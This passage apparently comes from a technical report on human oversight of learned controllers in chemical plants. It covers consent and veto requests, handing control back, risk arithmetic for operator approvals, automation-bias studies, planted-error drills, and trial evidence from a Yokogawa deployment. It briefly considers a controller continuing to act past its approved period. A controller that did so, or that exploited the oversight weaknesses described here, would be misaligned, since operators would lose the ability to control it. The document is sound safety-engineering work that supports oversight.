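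A strict budget would be dangerous in a plant, because a bad night could exhaust it before the worst upset began. It makes more sense as a limit on minor requests, with serious ones exempt. A fixed budget also doesn't account for how much attention the operator can spare, which is far more on a quiet night than in the middle of an alarm flood.

The European project AI4REALNET is working on another part of the rule for when an agent should ask, which is predicting when the agent will fail. In slides on its open-source software, AI4REALNET (2026) lists a tool that tries to predict this for grid agents. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, AI4REALNET has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, along with simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures to disturb the agents. Its test protocols include operators' workload and trust, which can't be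 measured in a contest between programs.

### What the request should contain

An operator can't give meaningful consent to "Allow automatic recovery?" The request has to say what the controller will do and where its permission ends. For the methanol tank whose pressure control has failed, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | Tank pressure has fallen for three minutes and the nitrogen flow is still low |
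| Action | Adjust the nitrogen valve to bring the pressure back to 1.20 bar |
| Duration | 10 minutes |
| Limits | Flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, changing by at most 1 each minute |
| Reasons to stop early | Pressure below 1.12 bar, or two flow meters that disagree |
| How to stop it | Press "Take back" or move the valve by hand |
| If nobody answers | The offer lapses after 60 seconds and the operator keeps control |
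| At the end | The valve stays where it is until the operator confirms the handback |

When the controller asks to take over, it should give a reason that describes the plant, such as a falling pressure, which the operator can check on the ordinary display. A reason such as "You appear to be overloaded" invites an argument about the operator's competence, and the controller's estimate of the operator's workload may be wrong.

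*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) accepts higher autonomy in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it, regain control in time and keep authority over high-consequence decisions. Stopping the controller must therefore be easier than starting it. Operators should be able to stop it with one press of a button, without a confirmation prompt, even if the controller's own computer has frozen.

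The deadline for an answer should come from the process. LookOut waited longer when it was more confident that the user wanted its help, and then withdrew. In a plant, the request has to lapse while the operator still has time to fix the problem by hand. If the request appears 400 seconds into the earlier 480-second time budget, an operator who refuses has only 80 seconds left, which is too little to make refusal a realistic option.

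While the controller is running, it and the operator may interfere with each other. If the operator slows the methanol pump to protect the tank, the pressure rises and the controller cuts the nitrogen, which undoes part of the benefit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* requires two-way communication when people and AI can both act, so that each side has a record of who is doing what. The operator's screen could show a coloured border around every valve and pump that the controller is using. The controller also needs to receive the operator's actions on nearby equipment as inputs.

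### Handing control back

Control must eventually return to the operator, and a bad handover can undo the recovery. The first danger is a sudden change in flow. Suppose the controller has settled on a flow of 5.6 and the plant then returns to a PID loop whose integral term still reflects conditions from ten minutes ago. The loop might set the flow to 3.0, nearly halving it. Control engineers avoid this with *bumpless transfer*, in which the idle loop keeps adjusting its stored values to match the actual valve position, so that it starts from 5.6.

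The second danger is that the operator gets the plant back without knowing what has happened to it. A couple of minutes before the controller hands back control, the screen should show the present readings, the changes the controller has made and anything still wrong. Even if the pressure is steady, the operator needs to know if the valve is already 95% open, because it can open little further to correct the next disturbance.

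An operator who was overloaded at the start may still be overloaded after ten minutes. If nobody confirms the handback, the controller shouldn't just give up control. It could hold the plant within the agreed limits for a few more minutes while an alarm goes to a colleague, then move the plant to a safe state that engineers chose in advance. The original request has to ask the operator to agree to this extension, because otherwise the controller would be continuing without permission.

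Sometimes the controller has to hand back control early. O'Hara and colleagues want automation to degrade safely and to alert operators in good time when conditions make it unreliable, so that they can become more involved. They also want displays that help operators tell whether the automation or the equipment has failed. This matters for handback because an operator who blames the controller for a stuck valve will take over and find that the valve doesn't respond to them either.

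### Consent or veto

Under a veto, the controller announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time. This differs from consent mainly when nobody answers. With the earlier figures, an unanswered request under consent leaves the operator's 30% chance of failure, while a veto reduces it to the controller's 5%. If both kinds of failure count as a loss of 100, a veto looks far better, with an expected loss of 5 rather than 30. If a failure caused by the controller counts as a loss of 600, perhaps because it damages a vessel that would otherwise have shut down safely, the expected loss is 30 either way.

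Pilots generally prefer automation that acts only with their consent. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents most often gave control as their main reason. They became more favourable to automation that acts unless they veto it when time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical. A plant upset brings time pressure and a high workload, but the tasks are rarely less critical, so the survey gives no clear answer for control rooms. It does suggest that people who want to approve everything in calm conditions may not want to when they are busy. The survey also found that 78.2% of the pilots had been surprised by automation at some time.

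Performance results are mixed. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which one person controlled several simulated vehicles. Performance was better when the automation needed the person's consent to act than when it acted unless the person intervened, or when the person controlled the vehicles manually.

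*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an experiment in which 12 people supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft on bombing missions. One group had tables of information, another had a visual timeline, and a third had the timeline with warnings of coming overload and suggestions for relieving it. For the fourth group, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds. This group did best on several measures and kept its aircraft waiting the least.

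The executive summary also reports more catastrophic errors with the veto, in which aircraft destroyed targets they should have left alone, but the evidence for this is weak. Each group had just three people, and there were only eight such errors in the whole experiment. The number of errors did not differ significantly between groups, and in the busier session the manual group also tended to make more of them than the two groups with levels of automation between manual and veto. The experiment did not test consent, which Mitchell and colleagues considered too similar to a veto to need its own group, so it can't show which of the two is better.

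Its result for the third group is more troubling for automation requests. This group received predictions of their own overload and offers of a way to avoid it, yet in the busy session they did significantly worse than the veto group. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to the display, which led people to try to reorganise the whole schedule for all four aircraft when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. A request in a plant should therefore offer one specific action, without a chart of everything that might go wrong in the next hour.

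Most of the waiting time in the experiment, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, came from people not realising that an aircraft needed them. An unanswered request in a control room may likewise mean that nobody has seen it, so silence is poor evidence of agreement.

A veto also requires the operator to judge when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, gave this problem to four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. Under the proposed rules, aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. In one exercise, an aircraft lost its radio near a stream of incoming traffic. The group considered taking control of every incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then only sending a warning, and found objections to each. They finally questioned whether they had to do anything. They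 had no time limit, so deciding would have been harder in a real incident.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. An operator who steps in early lacks the evidence to justify it, but waiting for that evidence means taking over a situation that is already getting worse. An alarm at a fixed threshold doesn't help much, because it will sound too early in some situations and too late in others. Dekker and Woods recommend that the automation continuously show how hard it is working to keep the process on target. On the methanol tank, the screen could plot the valve opening beside the pressure. If the valve has to open from 50% to 80% to hold the same pressure, the operator can start investigating before any limit is near.

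Some emergencies leave too little time even for a veto. Inagaki and colleagues describe three designs for a car whose cruise control can't brake hard enough for the traffic ahead. The first alerts the driver, the second brakes if the driver hasn't responded to an alert within two seconds, and the third brakes as it gives the alert. They place the third design at level 6.5 on Sheridan's scale, because it acts without waiting for the driver but tells the driver as it acts. In a plant, an interlock should handle any action that can't wait for the operator's answer.

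Inagaki and colleagues also tested the first design with 20 students in a driving simulator. The students took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake before they had the alerts, and 1.29 seconds after a series of correct alerts. When the system then missed an emergency, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had alerts. Ten of them faced a second miss immediately afterwards and responded in about their original time, but the students' trust in the alerts soon recovered. Operators could come to rely on the automation's requests in the same way, and take the absence of a request as a sign that they are coping.

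### Asking someone who is already overloaded

The main objection to automation requests is that they go to the person least able to judge them. The system sends a request when it estimates that the operator is overloaded, and the request adds to that load. If the estimate is right, the operator may approve the request with little thought.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation was carrying out the instruction wrongly, particularly when it did more than they expected.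 Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next.

The result is hard to dismiss because the participants were professionals using equipment they knew. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to list in each request everything the controller will change, including side effects, and to give the controller no power to change anything else. If the methanol request mentions only the nitrogen valve, the controller must not also slow the pump, even if that would help.

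Another remedy is to obtain consent before the upset, while the operator has time to think. At the start of a shift, an operator could authorise the controller to hold the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 for ten minutes if the pressure control fails and nobody has acted within 90 seconds. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes something similar for planning at TenneT. An operator would adopt a set of plans hours ahead, and the software would keep checking them against new forecasts and notify the operator if conditions went beyond a plan's limits. This design has not yet gone through trials.

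When an operator consents in advance, the controller acts during an upset unless the operator vetoes it. Advance consent also depends on the operator having foreseen the circumstances. Permission given at 6 a.m. may make no sense at noon if a technician has since started work on the valve. Each authorisation should therefore name its conditions, lapse at the end of the shift and stay on the screen while it is in force. Without an expiry time, it becomes permanent closed-loop operation, which requires much more testing.

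The request could instead go to a second person, such as a supervisor or an operator on a quieter unit. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one person controlling the same number of unmanned vehicles. But when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, one person did better, because the team had to spend effort on coordination. A colleague who has to ask what has already been tried may take longer to approve a request than the operator would. In an alarm flood that affects the whole site, there may be no colleague free to ask.

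Small, reversible steps make each approval easier to judge. O'Hara and colleagues describe computerised procedures that carry out a set sequence of steps and then stop for the operator, who can also choose to control each step. A controller could similarly ask to raise the nitrogen flow from 3 to 4, show that the pressure has stopped falling, and then ask to go further. If the first step is wrong, the operator can undo it before much has changed. But frequent requests interrupt the operator, and ten of them at 15 seconds each take two and a half minutes. Engineers could reduce the interruptions by having the controller combine steps that the operator can undo together into one request, and ask separately only before a step that is hard to reverse.

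In Koster and colleagues' design for sudden grid outages, the software detects the outage and alerts the operator, who tells it which region to work on and how many minutes it may take. The software then returns options within those limits. The operator needs enough spare attention to set the limits.

A better display may also remove the overload itself. Porat and colleagues watched five experienced operators monitor five unmanned aircraft, one at a time, by comparing readings on a screen with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes. When the researchers put all the aircraft on one screen and marked each reading as normal, borderline or faulty, the time fell to two minutes, and the operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. The same five people took part both times, so practice may explain some of the gain. Still, if a plant's logs show that operators keep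 failing at the same point, engineers should try a better display there before they build a controller that asks to take over.

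## How much protection a human approval gives

Requiring a person's approval before a learned controller can act gives some protection, but how much depends heavily on whether a fault that misleads the controller also misleads the operator.

### The arithmetic of an approval

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 of the controller's proposals is harmful, and that the operator wrongly approves 10% of the harmful ones. The share of proposals that are harmful and still reach the plant is

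$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

so the approval cuts the risk by a factor of ten.

Now suppose that the harmful proposals come from a flow meter that reads low, and that the operator relies on the same meter. These proposals look sensible on the operator's screen, so the operator approves 60% of them. As a result, 6 in every 10,000 proposals are harmful and get through, and the approval cuts the risk by a factor of only 1.7.

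A real plant would have a mixture. If shared faults cause 30% of the harmful proposals, the operator misses

$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

of them overall, and the approval is worth a factor of four. Even if shared faults caused only 10% of the harmful proposals, the operator could miss no more than about 4.4% of the others if the approval was still to be worth a factor of ten.

A second approver also adds less protection when both approvers tend to miss the same errors. Two people who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 6% if the second person missed 60% of what the first missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that image-search experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a second searcher helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen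 and Howe, 2016) cites one experiment in which the two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

### The credit that process safety gives an operator

Process engineers already have a method for deciding how much to rely on a person. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they choose an accident, estimate how often something could start it, and multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails:

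$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{start}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots$$

They then compare the result with the plant's maximum tolerable frequency. *Applying the layers of protection analysis (LOPA) method to high containment level biological facilities* (Harsono, Waters and colleagues, 2025), which explains the method, gives once in 100,000 years as a common target for the death of one worker.

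An alarm with a well-defined operator response can count as a layer if, like any other layer, it is specific to the hazard, independent of the other layers, dependable, and auditable through regular testing. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator's response to an alarm fails, which is the factor of ten in the example above. It also lists 0.01 for error by a trained person under no stress, but that would be too low for someone judging a black box's proposal during an upset.

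These are typical values rather than measurements of any particular crew, and Harsono and colleagues note that facilities generally set their own from operating experience. A plant would need strong results from its own operators to claim more than a factor of ten for an approval.

Suppose a controller makes 500 proposals a year, and 1 in 1,000 would kill a worker if nothing stopped it. A relief valve also protects the vessel, but fails one time in 100. The table shows how much the risk of a death depends on the operator.

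| | Operator misses 10% | Operator misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals that reach the plant | One in 20 years | One in 3.3 years |
| Deaths, allowing for the relief valve | One in 2,000 years | One in 333 years |
| Further reduction needed to meet the target | 50 times | 300 times |
| Rating of the extra safety function | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) rates the reliability of an automatic safety function from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times the plant needs it, and a SIL 2 function between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A plant that overestimates its operator's reliability could install an interlock with too low a SIL.

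The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the event that starts the accident. Where they aren't, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures and can include a shared cause. A stuck sensor is a shared cause if it leads to a bad proposal and also hides the error from the operator. If the alarm uses the same sensor, the plant shouldn't count the operator as two layers, one for judging the proposal and another for answering the alarm. Even with separate sensors, an operator who has just approved a recovery may be slow to believe an alarm that contradicts it.

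The layer also includes more than the operator's judgement, since HSE treats the sensor, alarm, response and equipment as one safety function. If the sensor fails 2% of the time, the alarm 1%, the operator 10% and the valve 2%, the whole chain fails with a probability of about 0.14, which is above 0.1. Slow responses also reduce the protection. In the earlier time budget for the formaldehyde plant, about 9% of operators with advice would still have been adjusting the valve at the deadline, not counting any who chose the wrong setting.

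Because the terms multiply, engineers can get the same benefit by reducing the number of harmful proposals. An automatic check that removes 90% of them gives as much protection as an operator who catches 90%, and it isn't affected by fatigue. Using both cuts the number that get through by a factor of 100 only if the operator still catches 90% of the harmful proposals that the check missed, which are likely to be the plausible ones.

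### Rare mistakes and absent-minded approval

At 500 proposals a year, a harmful one arrives every two years on average. If five crews share the work, each crew sees one about once a decade.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search described by Chen and Howe, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people miss 40% or more of rare targets, radiologists up to 30% and baggage screeners up to 95%.

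Judging a valve setting is different from searching an image because the operator can compare the setting with other readings. Still, operators will probably be more vigilant in a test where half the proposals are wrong than they would be in service.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is hard to fix. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor and occasionally intervene. They get little practice at intervening, so they need more training than before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to people who supervise AI agents. It cites evidence of reduced vigilance, and of over-reliance even among experts, especially when the work is slightly outside their expertise. An operator facing an unfamiliar upset is in much the same position.

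### The dispute over degrees of automation

Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments is the main support for the lumberjack effect. The losses in understanding and recovery were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which a controller does when it proposes an action for approval.

The loss can be modest. In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment, students who were used to the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but the number they resolved did not differ significantly. That delay matters a great deal for converging aircraft but much less for a tank that takes two hours to reach its limit.

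Students also rated their workload and fatigue on ten-point scales every three minutes. When a student's workload was one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue the factor was 1.4. If workload affected approvals in the same way, an operator who normally catches 90% of harmful proposals would catch about 75% when their workload was two points above their average. These figures may not be stable, however, because the study did not reproduce several links between students' condition and performance that the same research group had found earlier. Students resolved more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual, which doesn't fit the simple idea that trust makes people careless.

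Jamieson and Skraaning's contrary result deserves a lot of weight, even though Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues dispute it, because it comes from licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, a setting much closer to a real control room.

Because studies of experts are small, they can also miss a real effect. The delay in the air traffic experiment was 0.46 standard deviations, and a comparison of two separate groups would need about 75 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting 150 licensed operators for a simulator study would be very hard. Fewer are needed if every crew works under every condition, but crews then carry what they learn in one condition into the next.

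Professionals may be better than students at catching failures. They have years of experience with one plant, colleagues who can question a decision, and several instruments for checking the same quantity. A student who learned the task that morning has little to go on except the automation. But professionals have also watched a system be right for months, which could make them less careful. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were professionals, and they often let the automation carry out conflicting instructions. Plant managers therefore shouldn't assume either that their operators will behave like students or that experience will keep them from missing failures.

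### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

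One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to ignore the AI.

A plant will normally install a learned controller for a job that it does better than the operators, and in the experiments, adding a person lowered performance on such jobs. Approval can still be useful, because the experiments measured average performance, while approval is meant to stop a few dangerous actions. For example, an operator who refuses ten good settings, with a small loss each time, and one that would have burst a vessel has made the plant safer, even though most of the refusals were wrong.

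The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton, Onnasch and colleagues (2026) reanalysed them in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether each decision was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.3 standard deviations, though the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better one alone, by 0.31. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. In three studies with records of every trial, people learned over time to side with the AI where it was better, if the task gave them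 useful signals.

Repeated use without feedback may not improve operators' judgment of a controller's proposals. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Lu and Yin in which people who got little feedback fell back on rules of thumb, which led to both too much reliance and too little. Control rooms often provide poor feedback on these decisions. An operator who refuses a proposal never sees what it would have done, and one who approves a harmful proposal may see no harm for hours. Engineers could provide this feedback by replaying refused proposals, and a sample of approved ones, in a simulator and showing operators the results.

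### Explanations, stated confidence and deciding first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, recruited 199 people online to test several remedies for over-reliance on AI. Each person looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some also saw its stated confidence whenever it was uncertain. Others had to take an extra step designed to make them think. They had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

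| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once, with explanation | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion after an extra step | 27% | 48% |

The extra step recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The table also shows why a plant can't estimate the value of an approval from how well its operators diagnose faults unaided. Operators who know the right answer may still abandon it when a wrong one appears on the screen, so the plant has to measure their misses with the advice running.

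Stating the AI's confidence made no significant difference in this experiment. Across the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither stated confidence nor explanations made a significant difference. In a plant, stated confidence also gives the operator no warning about a stuck sensor, because nothing in a false but ordinary-looking reading would lower the controller's confidence.

The three extra steps did not differ significantly, so these results are no evidence that deciding first works better than a plain delay. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor guide to whether a design is safe.

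In many upsets, the operator would not have time to work out a full answer before seeing the controller's proposal. In a quicker version, the operator would say only whether the nitrogen flow should go up, go down or stay the same, and would then see the controller's value. If the two directions differ, the operator has a specific reason to check another gauge. Nobody has shown that this shorter step works, so a plant would have to test it in a simulator.

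### Planting wrong recommendations

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing people with deliberately wrong AI advice. They argue for the idea but don't report a trial of it. Airports already do something similar. Becker and colleagues describe software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners the threat wasn't real as soon as they detect it. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain.

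Planted errors may improve vigilance as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays, whether half or all of the added displays contained a T. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real one. Planting only wrong flow settings might therefore do little to help operators spot a wrong diagnosis. In Bahner and colleagues' training experiment, too, practice with missed faults didn't help students reject wrong diagnoses.

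Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result. They planted targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%, then compared one searcher who saw the planted targets with two searchers who didn't. In their more realistic experiment, people with planted targets found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target, but not clearly better at recognising one. Only 13 people searched with planted targets in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a real improvement. Even so, a plant should also count how often its operators refuse good proposals, because refusing the right action during an upset can cause an accident.

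If an operator approves a planted error on the live system, the software has to intercept the command before it reaches the equipment and immediately notify the operator that it was a test. Planting errors only in quiet periods avoids distracting operators from a real upset, but the results then apply only to those periods, so simulator sessions have to cover all other conditions.

To justify the usual credit, a plant has to show that operators miss fewer than 10% of wrong proposals. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 planted errors in a row without a miss, or 46 with one miss. If the plant mixed 29 planted errors into a year's 500 proposals, about 6% of the proposals operators saw would be wrong, compared with 0.1% without them. Operators may be more alert when wrong proposals are more common, so the plant can't keep claiming the same miss rate after it stops planting errors.

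### Protection or somebody to blame

Critics of human oversight say it can protect the company more than the public. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds examples in accounts of the Chernobyl disaster and the crash of Air France flight 447, and warns that a nurse told to supervise a medical chatbot could end up taking the blame in the same way.

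In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle, and struck and killed her. The safety driver had been negligent and later pleaded guilty. But *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that the driver alone carried criminal liability, although investigators had also documented engineering failures. An operator who approves a black box's harmful proposal could end up in the same position, despite having had much less chance to recognise the danger.

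People seem to notice when a choice isn't real. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Software let them choose from six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. After a crash that no action could have prevented, those who had only one option felt less responsible than the others. Their view of the developer's responsibility didn't change, so in effect they assigned less responsibility in total.

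The people with one option also made the best decisions in the earlier situations, because the option the software left them was always the right one. They rejected their only option in just 3% or so of decisions, but rejecting it couldn't have saved the drone. An operator who can only approve the controller's proposal or let the plant fail is in a similar position. Faas and colleagues found that people felt no less responsible when they had two options, which suggests that even one workable alternative might help. But they warn that designers could add a useless option to make a choice look real.

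Supporters of oversight reply that people do catch errors when they have the means to. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline who used a computed risk score when deciding which reports to pursue. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was a wrong estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study carries more weight than an online test with pictures of food because it observed experienced people doing real work. But its result is consistent with the objection, because hotline staff can compare the score with the details of the report, whereas an operator whose only flow meter is faulty has nothing to compare with the proposal.

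### When an approval may count as a safeguard

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor can reduce risk only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Combined with the requirements of LOPA, this suggests that a plant should count an approval as a layer of protection only if all of the following are true:

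- **Independent evidence:** the operator has a reading or other information that didn't come from the controller or its sensors, and that would reveal the harmful proposals in question.
- **Time:** even a slow operator can check the proposal before the deadline, and nothing happens if nobody answers.
- **A real refusal:** refusing stops the action, the operator has a workable alternative, and managers have agreed in writing not to punish a reasonable refusal.
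- **A manageable load:** requests are few enough for the operator to examine each one, including at the end of a night shift.
- **Measured performance:** the plant's own crews catch planted errors of the relevant kinds at the claimed rate, with the advice running, and repeat the test regularly.
- **No double counting:** the safety calculation doesn't already rely on the same person or the same sensor elsewhere.

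With all of these in place, 0.1 is a reasonable figure for the whole layer. If some harmful proposals come from a shared sensor, engineers should use the higher miss rate for those, as in the example where the overall figure was 0.25. If the operator has no independent evidence, no time or no real way to refuse, engineers should enter 1, as Harsono and colleagues do for any layer that doesn't apply to an accident. The approval may still be needed for other reasons, including legal ones, but an interlock or relief valve has to provide the protection.

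## Moving from simulator to live plant and staying in service

A learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa has run part of a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker, for over four years. Before it moved a valve by itself, it trained in a simulator, went through an engineering review and worked as an adviser for six months. The case is a useful model for bringing a learned controller into service, but the years of operation are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

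### The butadiene column

The column, at a plant in Yokkaichi, purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes. This was a good first job for a learned controller because the work took up a lot of the operators' time, the controller needed only two outputs, and a process that people can manage with adjustments 15 minutes apart usually leaves time to reverse a bad one.

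A conference report that Yokogawa sponsored describes the stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it.
2. Engineers reviewed the settings that the controller chose.
3. For six months, the controller proposed settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The controller then wrote its settings to the valves itself (closed loop), within rule-based limits. The alarms and interlocks stayed as they were.

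Each stage can catch different mistakes. In a simulator, engineers can cause upsets that nobody would risk on the real column. In a review, they may spot a setting that works only because of an error in the simulator. The advisory stage uses real instruments and feed while a person still looks at every value.

Even six months of using the controller as an adviser can't fully test how it will behave in closed loop. Operators skip the proposals they dislike, so nobody sees how those would have affected the column. They enter the rest after a delay, and the controller may behave differently when its settings take effect promptly. The first weeks of closed-loop operation are therefore a new trial.

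The closed-loop trial at Yokkaichi ran for 35 days (840 hours) without anyone having to take over manually. It lasted from 17 January to 21 February 2022, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). The column needed about 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS Materials officially adopted the controller in March 2023, so the "over four years" of service must count from the trial.

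These figures come from companies with an interest in the result. The article in Le Fil IA does not independently confirm them, because AI agents wrote it from another outlet's story and no person read it before publication. The 40% is a saving in the steam needed to hold a liquid level, compared with people adjusting valves by hand. A well-tuned MPC might have saved much of that steam.

Plant staff can measure the benefit of a new control more fairly by alternating between it and the old one over several months, because a simple before-and-after comparison also picks up changes in weather, feed and production rate. Luo and colleagues took this general approach with their cooling controller, running live A/B tests at both sites.

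Yokogawa has since made the technology a standard product. Its CENTUM R7.02 control system, with built-in AI functions, went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The learned controller now runs in the same computer as the PID loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens. Building it in saves installation work but also makes it easier to skip the simulator, review and trial that each column still needs for itself.

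### What a trial period can prove

Suppose a controller makes $n$ proposals in a trial and none is harmful. If each had an independent probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of such a clean trial would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Six months at one proposal every 15 minutes comes to about 17,000 proposals, so the bound is about 3 in 17,000. That sounds tiny, but the controller makes about 35,000 proposals a year, so the trial still allows some six harmful ones a year. The number of proposals cancels out of this calculation, which leaves only the length of the trial:

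| Clean trial | Harmful events that it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 a year |
| 6 months | 6 a year |
| 4 years | One every 16 months |
| 30 years | One every 10 years |

The 35 days without a manual takeover are therefore compatible with an average of one takeover about every 12 days. A plant could gather evidence faster by pooling trials, since 12 columns running for six months give six column-years of data. But the columns would have to be very similar and use the same version of the controller.

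To count as clean, an advisory trial must also have produced no harmful proposals, even among those that operators refused. Refused proposals are never carried out, so someone has to replay them in a simulator to find out what they would have done.

The formula assumes that proposals are independent, but a column hardly changes in 15 minutes. If a wrong setting tends to stay wrong for a whole day, the trial amounts to about 180 independent days. The bound is then about six bad days a year, each with up to 96 harmful proposals, instead of six harmful proposals a year. For conditions that change with the seasons, six months provides hardly more than one or two independent observations.

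Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how correlation between tests affects confidence in software for nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles. They found that treating tests as independent is sometimes safe, but that in other cases a system that never failed deserved less confidence than one that failed a few times. The system may have passed every test only because the tests kept repeating the same easy conditions.

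Even one failure greatly lengthens a trial. If the controller makes one harmful proposal in six months, the simple bound on such proposals rises from six a year to nine or ten. The plant would then need about three and a half more months without another harmful proposal to bring the bound back to six.

How much a trial proves also depends on how good the controller seemed beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing that initial confidence on the share of similar systems, tested in similar ways, that later proved sound. Suppose engineers give a 10% chance that a controller makes one harmful proposal a year, and a 90% chance that it never makes any. After six clean months, the probability that it is the bad one is

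$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-0.5}}{0.1\,e^{-0.5} + 0.9} \approx 6\%.$$

The trial has barely reduced the probability that the controller is bad. If a bad controller made six harmful proposals a year, the same trial would cut it from 10% to about 0.6%. Trials are good at exposing controllers that are often wrong, but one that is wrong once a year will usually pass.

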